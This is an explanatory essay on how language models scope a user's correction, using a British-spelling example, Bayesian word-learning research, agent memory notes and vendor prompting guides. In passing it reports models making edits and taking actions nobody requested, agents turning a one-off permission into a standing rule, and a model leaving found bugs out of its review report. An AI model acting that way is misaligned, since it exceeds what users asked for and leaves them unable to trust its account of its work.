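# Whether language models apply a user's correction to one instance or to the whole category

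## What a correction leaves open

A user corrects a language model by telling it that something in its output is wrong or unwanted, with or without supplying a replacement. The correction may concern a single word when the same kind of error runs through the rest of the text. The model can then change only the item the user mentioned (instance-level generalization) or also change other items of the same kind (category-level generalization). Researchers disagree about what models should do in this situation and what they actually do.

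Suppose a user asks for a web article about architecture and replies to the model's draft that "color" should be "colour". The user may want only that word changed, or every word that British writers spell with -our, such as "harbour". The user may also want all British spellings, including "grey" and "centre", or British usage in general, with 4 March written as 4/3 instead of 3/4 and building heights in metres. Each of these readings includes the one before it, but other readings don't fit this sequence. Canadians, for example, also tend to write "colour" and "centre" but keep the z in "analyze", so a model that assumes the user wants British spelling may make mistakes for a user in Toronto. It is also unclear whether the correction applies to this draft, to the conversation, or to everything the user asks for from now on.

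Under almost any of these readings, some items in the draft should stay as they are. The page's code uses `color`, a property in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and browsers ignore a line that uses "colour" instead. The article also quotes an American critic, whose words a careful editor would not change, and mentions the World Trade Center, which is a proper name.

The scope of a correction is the set of situations in which the user means it to apply. Uptake is applying the correction to the corrected item itself, here the word in the sentence about the facade. Transfer is applying it to new items inside the scope, and leakage is applying it to items outside the scope. A near miss is an item that resembles the corrected one but lies outside the scope, such as the CSS property. Which label fits depends on what the user meant, so changing "harbor" is transfer if the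 user wants British spelling and leakage if the user wanted one word fixed.

Suppose the user does want British spelling, but only in the article's own prose. Four outcomes are then possible:

| Outcome | "color" in the facade sentence | "harbor" and "center" in the prose | CSS property, quotation, "World Trade Center" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uptake | stays | stay | stay |
| Instance-level patch | changes | stay | stay |
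| Intended scope | changes | change | stay |
| Overreach | changes | change | change |

Real behaviour can fit more than one row. Replacing every "color" with "colour" is too narrow because it misses "harbor", and too broad because it breaks the stylesheet. Transfer and leakage need separate counts because a single scale from too narrow to too broad would hide this combination.

Published tests differ in how much of this they measure. In *RefuteBench*, Yan, Luo and Zhang (2024) gave a model a request, objected to its answer, and then either repeated the request or made a new one covered by the same feedback. Repeating the request tests whether the model applies the correction at all, and the new request is meant to test whether the correction carries over. In their translation task, the user wants "Apple" translated as the Chinese name of the company, and the new request is another sentence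 from the same document that contains the word. A model could pass by applying the fix wherever the word appears, without any notion of a category. A sentence counts as covered if it contains the word, so a sentence about the fruit would count too.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes near misses. One piece of feedback in the paper is to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. This applies to a request for a queue class in Python, but not to a question about the Haitian revolution. The near miss is a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. It mentions Python, but an answer in bare code would be useless.

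Spelling makes a realistic test case because most models write American English unless a user asks for something else. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British spellings and vocabulary, which gives some idea of how many changes a single "colour" might imply. They then had ten models answer questions in about 50 words each, and an automatic classifier labelled 66 to 79% of the answers American. When the prompt asked for British English, the classifier still labelled 45% of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions American, and 35% of its answers to conversational ones. These figures are not rates of American spelling, because the classifier has to label every answer American or British, even one with hardly any distinguishing words. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, a user who writes "colour" is asking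 for something other than the default, and even an explicit request for British English did not always override that default.

### Conversation, memory note and weights

A language model answers from its weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that encode what the model absorbed from its training text, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. The context is the text the model reads when it answers, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares to a "working memory". The application sends all of this text again at every turn, including standing instructions, the user's earlier messages, the model's own replies and any documents. If the user corrects a spelling to "colour" in the second message, the model has that correction at the tenth only because it reads the second message again.

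*How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, from Anthropic, puts the limit on a conversation's length at up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for current flagship Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application has the model summarize it and replaces the conversation with the summary, which can omit details. The exchange about the facade might be reduced to "user prefers British English", which already applies the correction to the whole category, or it might be left out entirely.

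In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues note in *Learning without training* (2025) that it works even for patterns the model did not see in training. In the standard demonstration, a prompt lists a few worked examples, such as "color, colour", "harbor, harbour" and "gray, grey", then ends on "center", and the model supplies "centre". According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues, who first defined the term in 2020, also meant it to cover natural-language instructions, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) adds role play. A correction is both a single worked example and a request, but the user need not say whether the request applies to one instance or to the whole category.

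A correction can outlast the conversation only if it is stored outside it. One way to store it is a memory note, which is text that an agent (a model that can act, for instance by editing files) writes in one session and reads in later ones. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, each session starts with a fresh context. The agent saves several types of notes as it works, including "feedback" notes, which hold the user's corrections. At the start of every later conversation, the program loads the beginning of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, while the detailed notes stay on disk until the agent opens them. The model reads the notes but isn't forced to follow them. Users can also write rules and tie them to particular files, so that a spelling rule loads when the agent opens the article's text but not when it opens the stylesheet.

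The scope of a correction can also change when the model saves it as a note. During the conversation, the model can see the facade sentence and the user's exact reply, but later it may have only the note. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three sets of situations: those in which the original interaction H warrants the preference, sc(H); those the memory m covers as written, sc(m); and those in which the agent acts on the memory. If sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), the agent broadened the preference when it wrote the note. If the note is accurate but the agent applies it to situations it doesn't cover, the agent overreached when it read the note.

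The minimal example from Liang and colleagues also applies to spelling. If a user wants British spelling for one client's website, the agent could record "British spelling for this client's site" or shorten that to "User wants British spelling", which drops the condition. An agent that follows the full note exactly makes no mistakes. If it follows the shortened note, its error rate is the probability that a later task falls outside the original context, which Liang and colleagues write as P(x ≠ c₀), where x is the new situation and c₀ the original one. If seven in ten later documents are for American readers, the agent uses the wrong spelling in all of those, although the preference it recorded was correct in its original context. Agents dropped conditions like this in these experiments. When users told a coding agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, between 69 and 94%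 of the resulting notes, depending on the model, stated a standing rule for future sessions.

Training can also put a correction into the weights. Stephan and colleagues started from single sentences such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They had GPT-4 write requests where the sentence applies and near misses where it does not. Then they trained a model to prefer revised answers on the in-scope requests and to keep its old answers on the near misses and on unrelated requests. The trained model no longer needs the sentence in its prompt. But the correction's scope has to be decided before training begins, because the training examples define it, and in this method GPT-4 makes that decision.

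### What the user's message supplies

Corrections differ in how much information they give the model. A user correcting "color" might supply the replacement ("It should be 'colour'"), state a rule ("Use British spelling"), give a reason ("Our readers are in Leeds"), or say only that the word is wrong ("That's spelled wrong").

A replacement settles how to fix the corrected item, but the model must infer what else to change. That inference depends more on knowledge of the world than on the user's wording. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday". If the user is talking about a meeting, every mention of that meeting should change, but not every Thursday in the document. A rule names a category but leaves its limits open. "Use British spelling", for example, does not mention quotations or code. A reason can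 widen or narrow the scope while the replacement stays the same. Having readers in Leeds is a reason to change the dates and units as well, but if the user had explained that the facade sentence quotes a British architect, the correction would apply only to the quotation. A bare objection leaves the most open, because the model must work out what is wrong before it can look for the same fault elsewhere.

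Users often object to a model's work without saying what they want instead. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found 101 instances of feedback in 223 English conversations between people and chatbots. In 18 of them, the user pointed out an error and said something about what it was or how to fix it; in 13, the user said only that the answer was wrong. In most of the others, the user rephrased the request or asked for clarification. Programmers seem to leave more unsaid. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages to coding agents. Of these, 178 identified a problem in the work, and 135 of those did not state what the user wanted instead. The two papers sorted messages by different criteria, and the chatbot study had only 31 cases in which users pointed out an error, so the contrast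 is only suggestive.

Liu and colleagues also have indirect evidence that reasons help. Their system stores each requirement it learns from corrections with an explanation of the context and rationale behind it. When they removed the explanations but kept the requirements, the share of requirements the agent met fell by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points across three benchmarks and two models. The system had inferred the explanations from exchanges with simulated users, so the result tests the value of having a reason available more directly than the effect of a real user stating one.

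A model that is unsure how widely a correction applies could ask the user. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Not every correction calls for a question, but at that rate agents must be deciding the scope of most corrections on their own.

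### Which scope is right, and which one models adopt

A single correction is compatible with many scopes, and the correction to "colour" alone cannot rule out any of those listed above. What a model should do is therefore a separate question from what models do. An experiment can show that a model changed one word and left "harbor" alone, but calling that an error requires a judgement about what the user wanted, or about what a model may assume when the user has not said.

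Some people think models should infer from the evidence which category a correction covers, and they can calculate how strongly a given correction favours each candidate category. Others think the user should say how widely a correction applies. Some researchers find that models apply corrections too narrowly, while others find that they apply them too broadly. These positions reflect disagreements about whether models learn rules from context or compare new cases with examples, whether they misunderstand corrections or understand them and fail to act on them, whether training helps, and how to measure the result.

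## The view that a model should infer the category from the evidence

Someone who hears a Dalmatian called a "dog" can't tell from that alone whether the word also covers poodles or cats. Children of two or three still learn what such words cover from a few examples, usually without anyone telling them where the category ends. A model that reads "'color' should be 'colour'" similarly isn't told how far the correction extends, and the case for letting it infer the scope comes from research on how people learn words.

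In experiments, people and animals that have learned a response to one stimulus extend it less to stimuli that are less similar, and the drop is roughly exponential. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard explained this pattern by reasoning that the learner knows the stimulus belongs to some category that matters, such as food that is safe to eat, but doesn't know how far the category extends. Many of the possible categories that contain the stimulus also contain very similar ones, but few contain very different ones. A learner who weighs all these possibilities will therefore generalize less as similarity decreases.

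### Learning a category from a few examples

Shepard's account dealt with a single example. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied what changes when there are several. They showed 22 students photographs of objects with invented names ("Here is a fep") and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. Some names came with one example and others with three. The three examples could be nearly identical (Dalmatians), from one everyday category (different dogs) or from one broad category (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). The study did the same with vegetables and vehicles, and the percentages below are averages across all three groups.

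| Examples of a "fep" | Chose other dogs | Chose other animals |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% |

The drop from 76 to 16% suggests the students noticed that it would be an odd coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians if "fep" meant any dog. A learner who only ruled out impossible meanings would have had no reason to change, because three Dalmatians are consistent with exactly the same categories as one.

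Xu and Tenenbaum found the same narrowing in three- and four-year-olds, and tested whether repetition alone could produce it. The experimenter either named one object three times or named three similar objects once each. The children extended the name to the wider ordinary kind 40% of the time when one object was named repeatedly, but only 6% of the time when three objects were named. By the same logic, a user who corrects "color", "harbor" and "flavor" has given three examples, while a user who complains three times about "color" in the facade sentence has given only one.

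Users tend to make corrections one at a time, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum's students saw their examples together. Spencer and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect reversed when the pictures appeared one after another, which would make it a poor guide to conversations. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 600 participants to find out why. They reproduced both results and found that the order of the trials mattered a great deal, while the timing of the pictures mattered little. Participants who began with the single examples showed a large effect regardless of timing, but those who began with the sets of three kept choosing narrowly even when a later name came with one picture. Lewis and Frank think these participants still had the earlier pictures in mind and did not treat the new one as the only example. A language model is in a similar position late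 in a conversation, when the earlier corrections are still in its context.

### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain these choices with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift belief among competing hypotheses. Let X be the n examples seen so far and h a candidate category. The prior, p(h), is how plausible the learner finds h beforehand. The likelihood, p(X|h), is how probable these examples would be if h were the right category. The posterior, p(h|X), is how plausible h is afterwards:

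p(h|X) = p(X|h) p(h) / Σ p(X|h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates h′. If each example is a random draw from the category, every one of its |h| members has a 1/|h| chance of coming up, so

p(X|h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

when h contains all the examples, and 0 when it doesn't. This is the size principle. Among the categories that fit, smaller ones gain on larger ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. To decide whether a new item belongs, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the candidates that contain it.

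Tenenbaum tested the idea on numbers in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. Eight people saw one or four numbers that a computer program accepts and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only the number 16, they rated most numbers about equally, with 8 slightly above 9 and 17 slightly above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although all four numbers are also even. There are 7 powers of two (counting 1) and 50 even numbers between 1 and 100, so one example favours the powers of two over the even numbers by about 7 to 1, and four examples favour them by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1.

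The shift to a firm rule did not always happen. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, ratings declined with distance from the examples and were below one half two or three numbers away. Many intervals of similar size fit these examples, such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24, and the size principle barely distinguishes between them. Corrections probably differ in the same way. "Use 'colour'" has a few well-separated readings, so a second correction could show which one the user means, but "this paragraph is too long" fits many overlapping limits on length. In an earlier task with densely overlapping candidates, Tenenbaum's model needed about 50 examples to converge.

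The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, the figure fell to 74%. A version that kept the size principle but always chose the smallest category that fit accounted for only 47%, mostly because it generalized too little after one example. The sample was only eight people and the model had two adjustable parameters, but the differences in fit are large. Results for language models have been less consistent. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found little sign of the effect in five now-outdated models unless the prompt drew attention to the candidate categories. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's o1-mini rarely generalized beyond a single example.

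### One correction to "color"

Suppose a user corrects a model's "color" to "colour", and the correction could apply to only three categories: the word "color" alone, the 40 words that British writers spell with -our, or all 1,600 words that they spell differently from Americans. Suppose also that the model gives these categories prior probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, so it is fairly confident that a user who fixes one British spelling wants them all. All these numbers are invented.

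The answer depends on how the corrected word was chosen as the example. Under strong sampling, the example is a random draw from the category, and the size principle applies. Under weak sampling, the item was picked for reasons unrelated to the category, and the user only labelled it. Every scope that contains the item then has the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior.

| Scope | Words | Prior | Posterior, strong sampling | Posterior, weak sampling |
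|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| -our words | 40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| All British spelling | 1,600 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Each value in the strong-sampling column is the prior divided by the size of its scope (0.01, 0.00225 and 0.00056), scaled so that the three add up to 1. Changing one word is now the best guess, even though its prior was very low. The probability that "harbor" should change is the sum of the two wider scopes, or 0.22, compared with 0.99 under weak sampling. Two models with the same priors could therefore reasonably respond to the same message in opposite ways if one assumes strong sampling and the other assumes weak sampling.

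A second correction can remove the disagreement between the two assumptions or increase it. If the user next changes "organize" to "organise", neither narrow scope contains that word, so all the probability moves to British spelling under both assumptions. If the user corrects "harbor", the disagreement grows. Under strong sampling, the -our scope now has a probability of 0.99, because two words drawn from 1,600 would rarely both end in -our, while under weak sampling British spelling remains at 0.91.

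### How the user comes to correct one word

A user can correct only what the model wrote, so it is unrealistic to treat a correction as a random draw from 1,600 words. The model wrote "color" because the article was about a facade. It didn't write "aluminum" or "plow", so the user couldn't object to them. The model's errors therefore partly determine which words the user corrects, and this is closer to weak sampling.

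Xu and Tenenbaum describe another of their experiments, in which either the experimenter or the child chose the examples. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she named one object and asked the child to find two more, offering a sticker if both were right. The children chose cautiously, picking objects much like the first, so both groups saw nearly the same three labelled examples. Children who had watched the experimenter choose applied the name only to the narrow category, while those who had chosen for themselves extended it to the broader one. Adults did the same. Bayes' rule predicts this difference, because a child who doesn't know what "fep" means cannot be drawing at random from the feps.

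People do take account of who chose the examples, but many apparently do so only slightly. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times with adults. All five results were in the same direction as the original, although only two were statistically significant. They combined these results with the two original experiments and estimated the difference between the conditions at about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of what the original experiments had suggested.

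A correction fits neither condition exactly. The model chose the words in the draft, as the child chose the objects, but the user decides which words to correct, whereas the experimenter labelled every object the child picked. A better calculation would use the number of words the user could have corrected in this draft, which the model can count. Suppose the draft contains "color", "harbor", "center", "organize" and "gray", once each, and the user picks one of the in-scope errors at random. The chance of picking "color" is then 1 if the user wants only that word changed, 1/2 if the user wants the -our words changed, and 1/5 if the user wants British spelling throughout. With the same priors as before, the posteriors are 0.04 for the single word, 0.19 for the -our words and 0.77 for British spelling. Strong sampling over the whole dictionary had put British spelling at 0.04.

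Users may not pick at random either. If they correct the first wrong word they see, and that word is "color", they would have corrected it under any of the three scopes, so weak sampling is the right assumption. A user who is trying to teach the language model would choose more deliberately. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) model a teacher who picks examples to help a learner acquire a concept, and a learner who takes that purpose into account. Their model predicted people's behaviour well in three experiments, on concepts defined by rules, by prototypes and by causal structure. On this account, "color" is an odd choice for a teacher who wants British spelling throughout the draft. "Organize" would be better because it rules out both narrow scopes, so a teacher who passes over it to correct "color" is hinting at a narrower scope.

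Inferring the category from a correction is reliable only if the user is trying to teach the model. Someone who wants an article finished may fix only the errors they happen to notice, and the model would then mistake an accidental selection for a hint. The wording of the message can help. A user who writes "For instance, 'color' should be 'colour'" is giving an example and presumably expects the model to find the other cases.

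### What the user leaves uncorrected

The words a user leaves uncorrected are also evidence. In Xu and Tenenbaum's framework, if the user says to leave a word alone, any scope that contains it has a likelihood of zero. Not mentioning the word is weaker evidence against those scopes, since the user may have missed it.

Suppose the user catches 70% of the errors that matter to them, and the draft contains an "organize" that they did not correct. If they wanted British spelling throughout, the chance of their missing it was 0.3. If they wanted only "color" or the -our words, there was nothing to miss. Under weak sampling, the three weights become 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the posteriors are 0.03, 0.24 and 0.73. British spelling is still the best guess, but a second silence, over "center", would bring it down to 0.45 and put the -our words slightly ahead at 0.50. (The calculation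 with five words on the page already charges the broad scope for the four that the user left alone, so a model should not apply both.)

People draw this kind of conclusion from an early age. Lewis and Frank describe an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues in which children saw a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate one function of a toy, or saw someone seem to set it off by accident. The children who saw the teacher later discovered fewer of the toy's other functions, as if they assumed a teacher would have shown them any others worth finding.

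Silence can also mislead a model in several ways. Users tend to miss errors in clusters, because someone who skims a paragraph skips every error in it, so the second uncorrected word should count for less than the first. Some users correct one instance and expect the model to fix the rest. If half of all users who want British spelling do this, the chance that such a user leaves "organize" uncorrected rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and the broad scope keeps a posterior of 0.85. The user may also have read "organize" and approved of it. Oxford University Press uses both "colour" and "organize", as do many Canadians. None of the three scopes in the example describes such a user, so the model could not infer the right one until someone added it to the list.

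### Where the prior comes from

The most serious objection to this approach is that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the example, the one-word scope had a prior of 0.01. If that had been 0.0005, with the difference going to the -our words, strong sampling would have given 0.14, 0.70 and 0.16, making the -our words the best guess. The user's message is the same in both cases, and the model cannot learn from it whether one user in a hundred or one in two thousand wants only a single word changed.

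The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that choosing a better number would not solve this problem. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though only the first implies that emeralds nobody examines by that date are green. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. Corrections can have grue-like scopes too, such as British spelling until Monday and American spelling afterwards, or British spelling in every word except "theatre". The user's corrections so far fit these scopes as well as they fit British spelling throughout.

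The size principle doesn't help, because a contrived scope can be smaller than a natural one. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave equal priors to every possible set of items would always prefer the set containing only the examples, and so would never generalize. Under weak sampling, the same learner would give every other word a 50% chance of belonging to the category, because exactly half of all the sets that contain "color" also contain "harbor", and the same is true for any other word. A learner can therefore generalize from examples only if it has already dismissed nearly all the sets that fit them.

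Defenders of inference accept this but reply that a prior can rest on evidence. Goodman's own answer was that people project "green" because they have projected it successfully many times before, while "grue" has no such record. Xu and Tenenbaum built their candidate categories from people's judgements of how similar the objects were. This makes their model's fit less impressive, because in the main experiment the same students provided the ratings and were told to judge by the features that had guided their earlier choices. Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, constructed the candidates automatically and balanced priors against likelihoods to keep the learner from generalizing too little or too much.

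A language model's training text contains a lot of relevant evidence. Writers who use "colour" nearly always use "centre", seldom switch to American spelling on Mondays, and don't respell the names of American buildings. These patterns are good reason to give British spelling a high prior and the grue-like scopes almost none. They are weaker evidence about what users want when they correct a draft, because published text shows how people write but not how widely they mean their corrections to apply. Developers could learn more about that by asking users, or by looking at what users go on to correct after a model changes one word.

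A model cannot avoid the objection by refusing to generalize, because that is also a guess about what the user wants. If it changes "color" but leaves "harbor", it acts as though the user probably meant only the one word. The strongest argument for inference is that a model has to act on some prior anyway, and an explicit prior can be checked against what users turn out to want. But even a prior that is right about most users will be wrong about some, who will have to correct the draft again.

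## The view that the user should say how far a correction reaches

One convention is that the model changes only what the user mentioned, and a user who wants more asks for it. For example, someone who wants British spelling throughout an article writes "use British spelling in the article, but leave the code alone". The model then has far less to guess, and can rely much less on a prior than it does in the inferential approach.

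### The case for a literal default

Anthropic moved its models in this direction in 2026. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results, because the new model took instructions literally where earlier ones had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, which covers the next version, adds that the model "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", especially at low effort, a setting that limits how much computation the model spends. It advises users who want an instruction to apply broadly to state its scope, as in "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". Anthropic gives precision and predictability as the benefits, mainly for developers with carefully tuned prompts and automated pipelines. The guide covers instructions in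 general and gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how often the model would leave "harbor" unchanged after a correction to "color".

For corrections, the best argument is that an edit that reaches too far is harder for the user to catch than one that doesn't reach far enough. After a literal edit, the user knows that only the sentence they corrected has changed. After a broader edit, they have to check the whole draft again, including places they had no reason to look at. If the model respells the CSS property "color" as "colour", the article still reads well but the page loses its colours. A leftover "harbor" is at least in text that the user was going to read anyway.

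Users do complain about edits they didn't ask for. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about their use of chatbots and coding assistants. One said the assistant usually tried to do more than asked, "messing up other parts of my code". According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, telling that model to report nearby problems instead of fixing them substantially reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in how often it completed the task. But those additions were things like extra test files and fixes to neighbouring code, whereas a second American spelling in the same article is much closer to what the user asked about.

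Literal errors aren't always easy to see, either. A user who skims past "harbor" will publish it. Anthropic describes a worse case in code review, where developers often tell the model to report only serious problems. Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as before and find the minor bugs, but leave them out of its report. The developer can't tell from the shorter list whether the model missed the bugs or left them out.

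### What developers advise now

Anthropic's later guidance warns more often about models that do too much. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions occasional unrequested actions, such as drafting an email. *Prompting best practices*, which summarizes how each model differs from others, lists literal instruction following for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 but not for the newer Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't mention it either. These lists mostly record changes from earlier models, so the omission is only weak evidence that the newest ones generalize more.

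Anthropic's suggested instructions for these models don't tell them to take requests literally. The one for Opus 5 begins "Deliver what was asked, at the scope intended", and the one for Fable 5.1 tells the model not to "quietly narrow, widen, or swap" the scope of a request. A model that follows either instruction still has to work out what the user intended.

Other advice also combines literal reading with some room for judgement. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5, a model it has since superseded, as interpreting prompts in "a literal and thorough manner", while the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on a tip to let Fable decide when to write tests, instead of giving it a rule about which changes need them. He then told it, "For all coding tasks use your judgement" to pick a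 cheaper model for the work. The first four words set the instruction's scope, and the rest leaves decisions within that scope to the model.

### How a reason narrows the scope

A user can also convey the scope of a correction by giving a reason for it. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic advised against the instruction "NEVER use ellipses". It recommended explaining that ellipses should be avoided because a text-to-speech engine would read the answer aloud and wouldn't know how to pronounce them, and added that Claude was "smart enough to generalize from the explanation". The current guide keeps the example and the advice, so Anthropic evidently thinks a model can follow instructions literally and still generalize from reasons.

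Unlike the rule alone, the explanation about ellipses lets the model infer how far the instruction reaches. The instruction covers other things that a text-to-speech engine can't pronounce, perhaps emoji or a table, but not notes that nobody will hear, where ellipses would do no harm.

A user's reason can show how far a correction reaches. Suppose the user changes "color" to "colour" and adds, "We follow Oxford University Press." The model should then change "harbor" and "center" but keep "organize". Several more corrections might not have shown that "organize" should stay, since a user who wanted "organise" would also correct "harbor" and "center".

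A user's reason for a correction also helps the model decide which similar cases to leave unchanged. If the user wants British spelling because the readers are in Leeds, the model can check whether changing each word would help those readers. Changing the CSS property `color` wouldn't help because they never see it, and they would expect the World Trade Center to keep its own spelling. The test is imperfect because they might find a quotation from an American critic easier to read in British spelling, so the model must also follow the editorial convention of not altering quotations.

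### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues (2022), in *How to Talk So AI Will Learn*, worked out when it is better to tell an agent what to do and when to tell it what the speaker values. Their agent faces a series of choices. Each option *a* has features φ(a), to which the speaker assigns weights *w*. The reward for choosing an option is w·φ(a), the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Only the speaker knows the weights. An instruction names an option to take, while a description gives the weight of a feature.

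Instructions work better when the speaker can see the options and the agent will make only that choice, because the speaker can name the best option. A single description might lead the agent to a poor one, since it leaves out the other features. Descriptions work better when the agent will go on to make choices the speaker can't see in advance, because a feature's weight applies wherever the feature appears, while an option named earlier may no longer be available. This advantage grows as the agent has to do more on its own.

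The instruction "Change 'color' to 'colour' in the facade sentence" suits a user who is going through a draft line by line. If the model will write the client's next twenty articles unsupervised, "this client's readers are British and dislike Americanisms" is more useful because it also covers words the user hasn't seen yet. The case for taking corrections literally by default is therefore strongest for closely supervised editing and gets weaker as agents work longer without supervision.

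An instruction also carries some information about values. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers which feature weights would have made the speaker's words worth saying, and it recovered people's preferences in an experiment. It resembles the learner in the previous section, who considers how the user came to pick one word. But the speaker in this model knows exactly what every feature is worth, and real users often don't.

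### Users who do not say what they want

The main objection to making users state the scope of a correction is that many don't even state the correction. Liu and colleagues examined 331 messages to coding agents, and in about two in five, the user named a problem but not the result they wanted. In 195, the user did state a requirement of some kind, mostly a preference about how the agent should work or present its results. But a requirement can leave its scope open, as "use 'colour'" does, and Liu and colleagues didn't count how many users specified where a requirement applied.

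These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 follow-up messages, from which the researchers removed new tasks, confirmations and other messages that weren't corrections or clarifications. They sorted the rest with help from a language model and reviewed the ambiguous cases and some random ones, so a different sorting could change the exact percentages. Even so, if models relied on users to state the scope of a correction, a large share of these messages would give them little guidance.

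The interviews by Sharma and colleagues suggest why. Some participants couldn't put the problem into words. One knew what they wanted but couldn't "phrase it so the model understands", and another found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Others didn't want to make the effort and just repeated the request. Participants typically made comments such as "Improve the flow", and almost all their feedback was about the output in front of them. Four of the five inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

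The same interviews also count against a purely literal model. One participant complained that the coding tool Cursor "just takes your command as law" without asking for clarification, and several others agreed. At least two of these participants also objected to assistants doing more than they had been asked. They wanted the model to recognize what they meant, and neither a narrow nor a broad default would do that.

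Some of this may be due to the software. Sharma and colleagues built a version of the chat interface with six aids, each meant to remove an obstacle they had identified in the interviews. Twenty people used both this version and ordinary ChatGPT, and gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. Users can evidently say more than they usually do, though the study was small and didn't test whether they would say how far a correction reaches.

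A user may also leave a requirement unstated because they haven't thought about it. Someone who corrects "color" to "colour" may have no view about "organize" until it is pointed out. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes working with that model as a process of discovering such gaps before, during and after the work, in which the model makes its best guess whenever it meets one.

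### Asking about scope

The model can point it out by asking. Whether a question is worth the user's time depends on how likely the model is to guess wrong and how much a wrong guess would cost. Let p be the probability that the user wants a particular word changed, m the cost of leaving it when they do, u the cost of changing it when they don't, and a the cost of answering a question. Changing the word has an expected cost of (1 − p)u, and leaving it has an expected cost of pm. If the answer settles the matter, the model should ask when

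a < min[pm, (1 − p)u]

Suppose the user spends one minute fixing a missed change, four minutes fixing an unwanted change because it is harder to find, and a quarter of a minute answering a question. The probabilities below for "harbor" and "organize" come from the earlier example in which the user picked one of five American spellings in the draft. The other numbers are invented.

| Word in the draft | Probability the user wants it changed | Expected cost of changing it | Expected cost of leaving it | Best action |
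|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harbor" | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.96 | Change it |
| "organize" | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | Ask |
| `color` in the CSS | 0.01 | 3.96 | 0.01 | Leave it |

A literal default would also leave "harbor" unchanged, although changing it is the better choice even when an unwanted change is four times as bad as a missed one. The default is right for "harbor" only if an unwanted change is at least 24 times as bad. That could be true in a legal contract or in software that controls payments, but it is unlikely in a web article. For "organize", asking the user one question is better than guessing either way, and the answer would probably settle "center" and "gray" too.

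Anthropic suggests a similar rule in its guidance for Fable 5.1: the model should make routine decisions itself and check in "only when different readings would lead to materially different work". But the model has to notice that there is more than one reading. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from programming tasks and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents did considerably better when they asked, but they had trouble telling which tasks were missing information. The newer agents that Baumann and colleagues observed still rarely asked, although their figures don't show how many turns called for a question.

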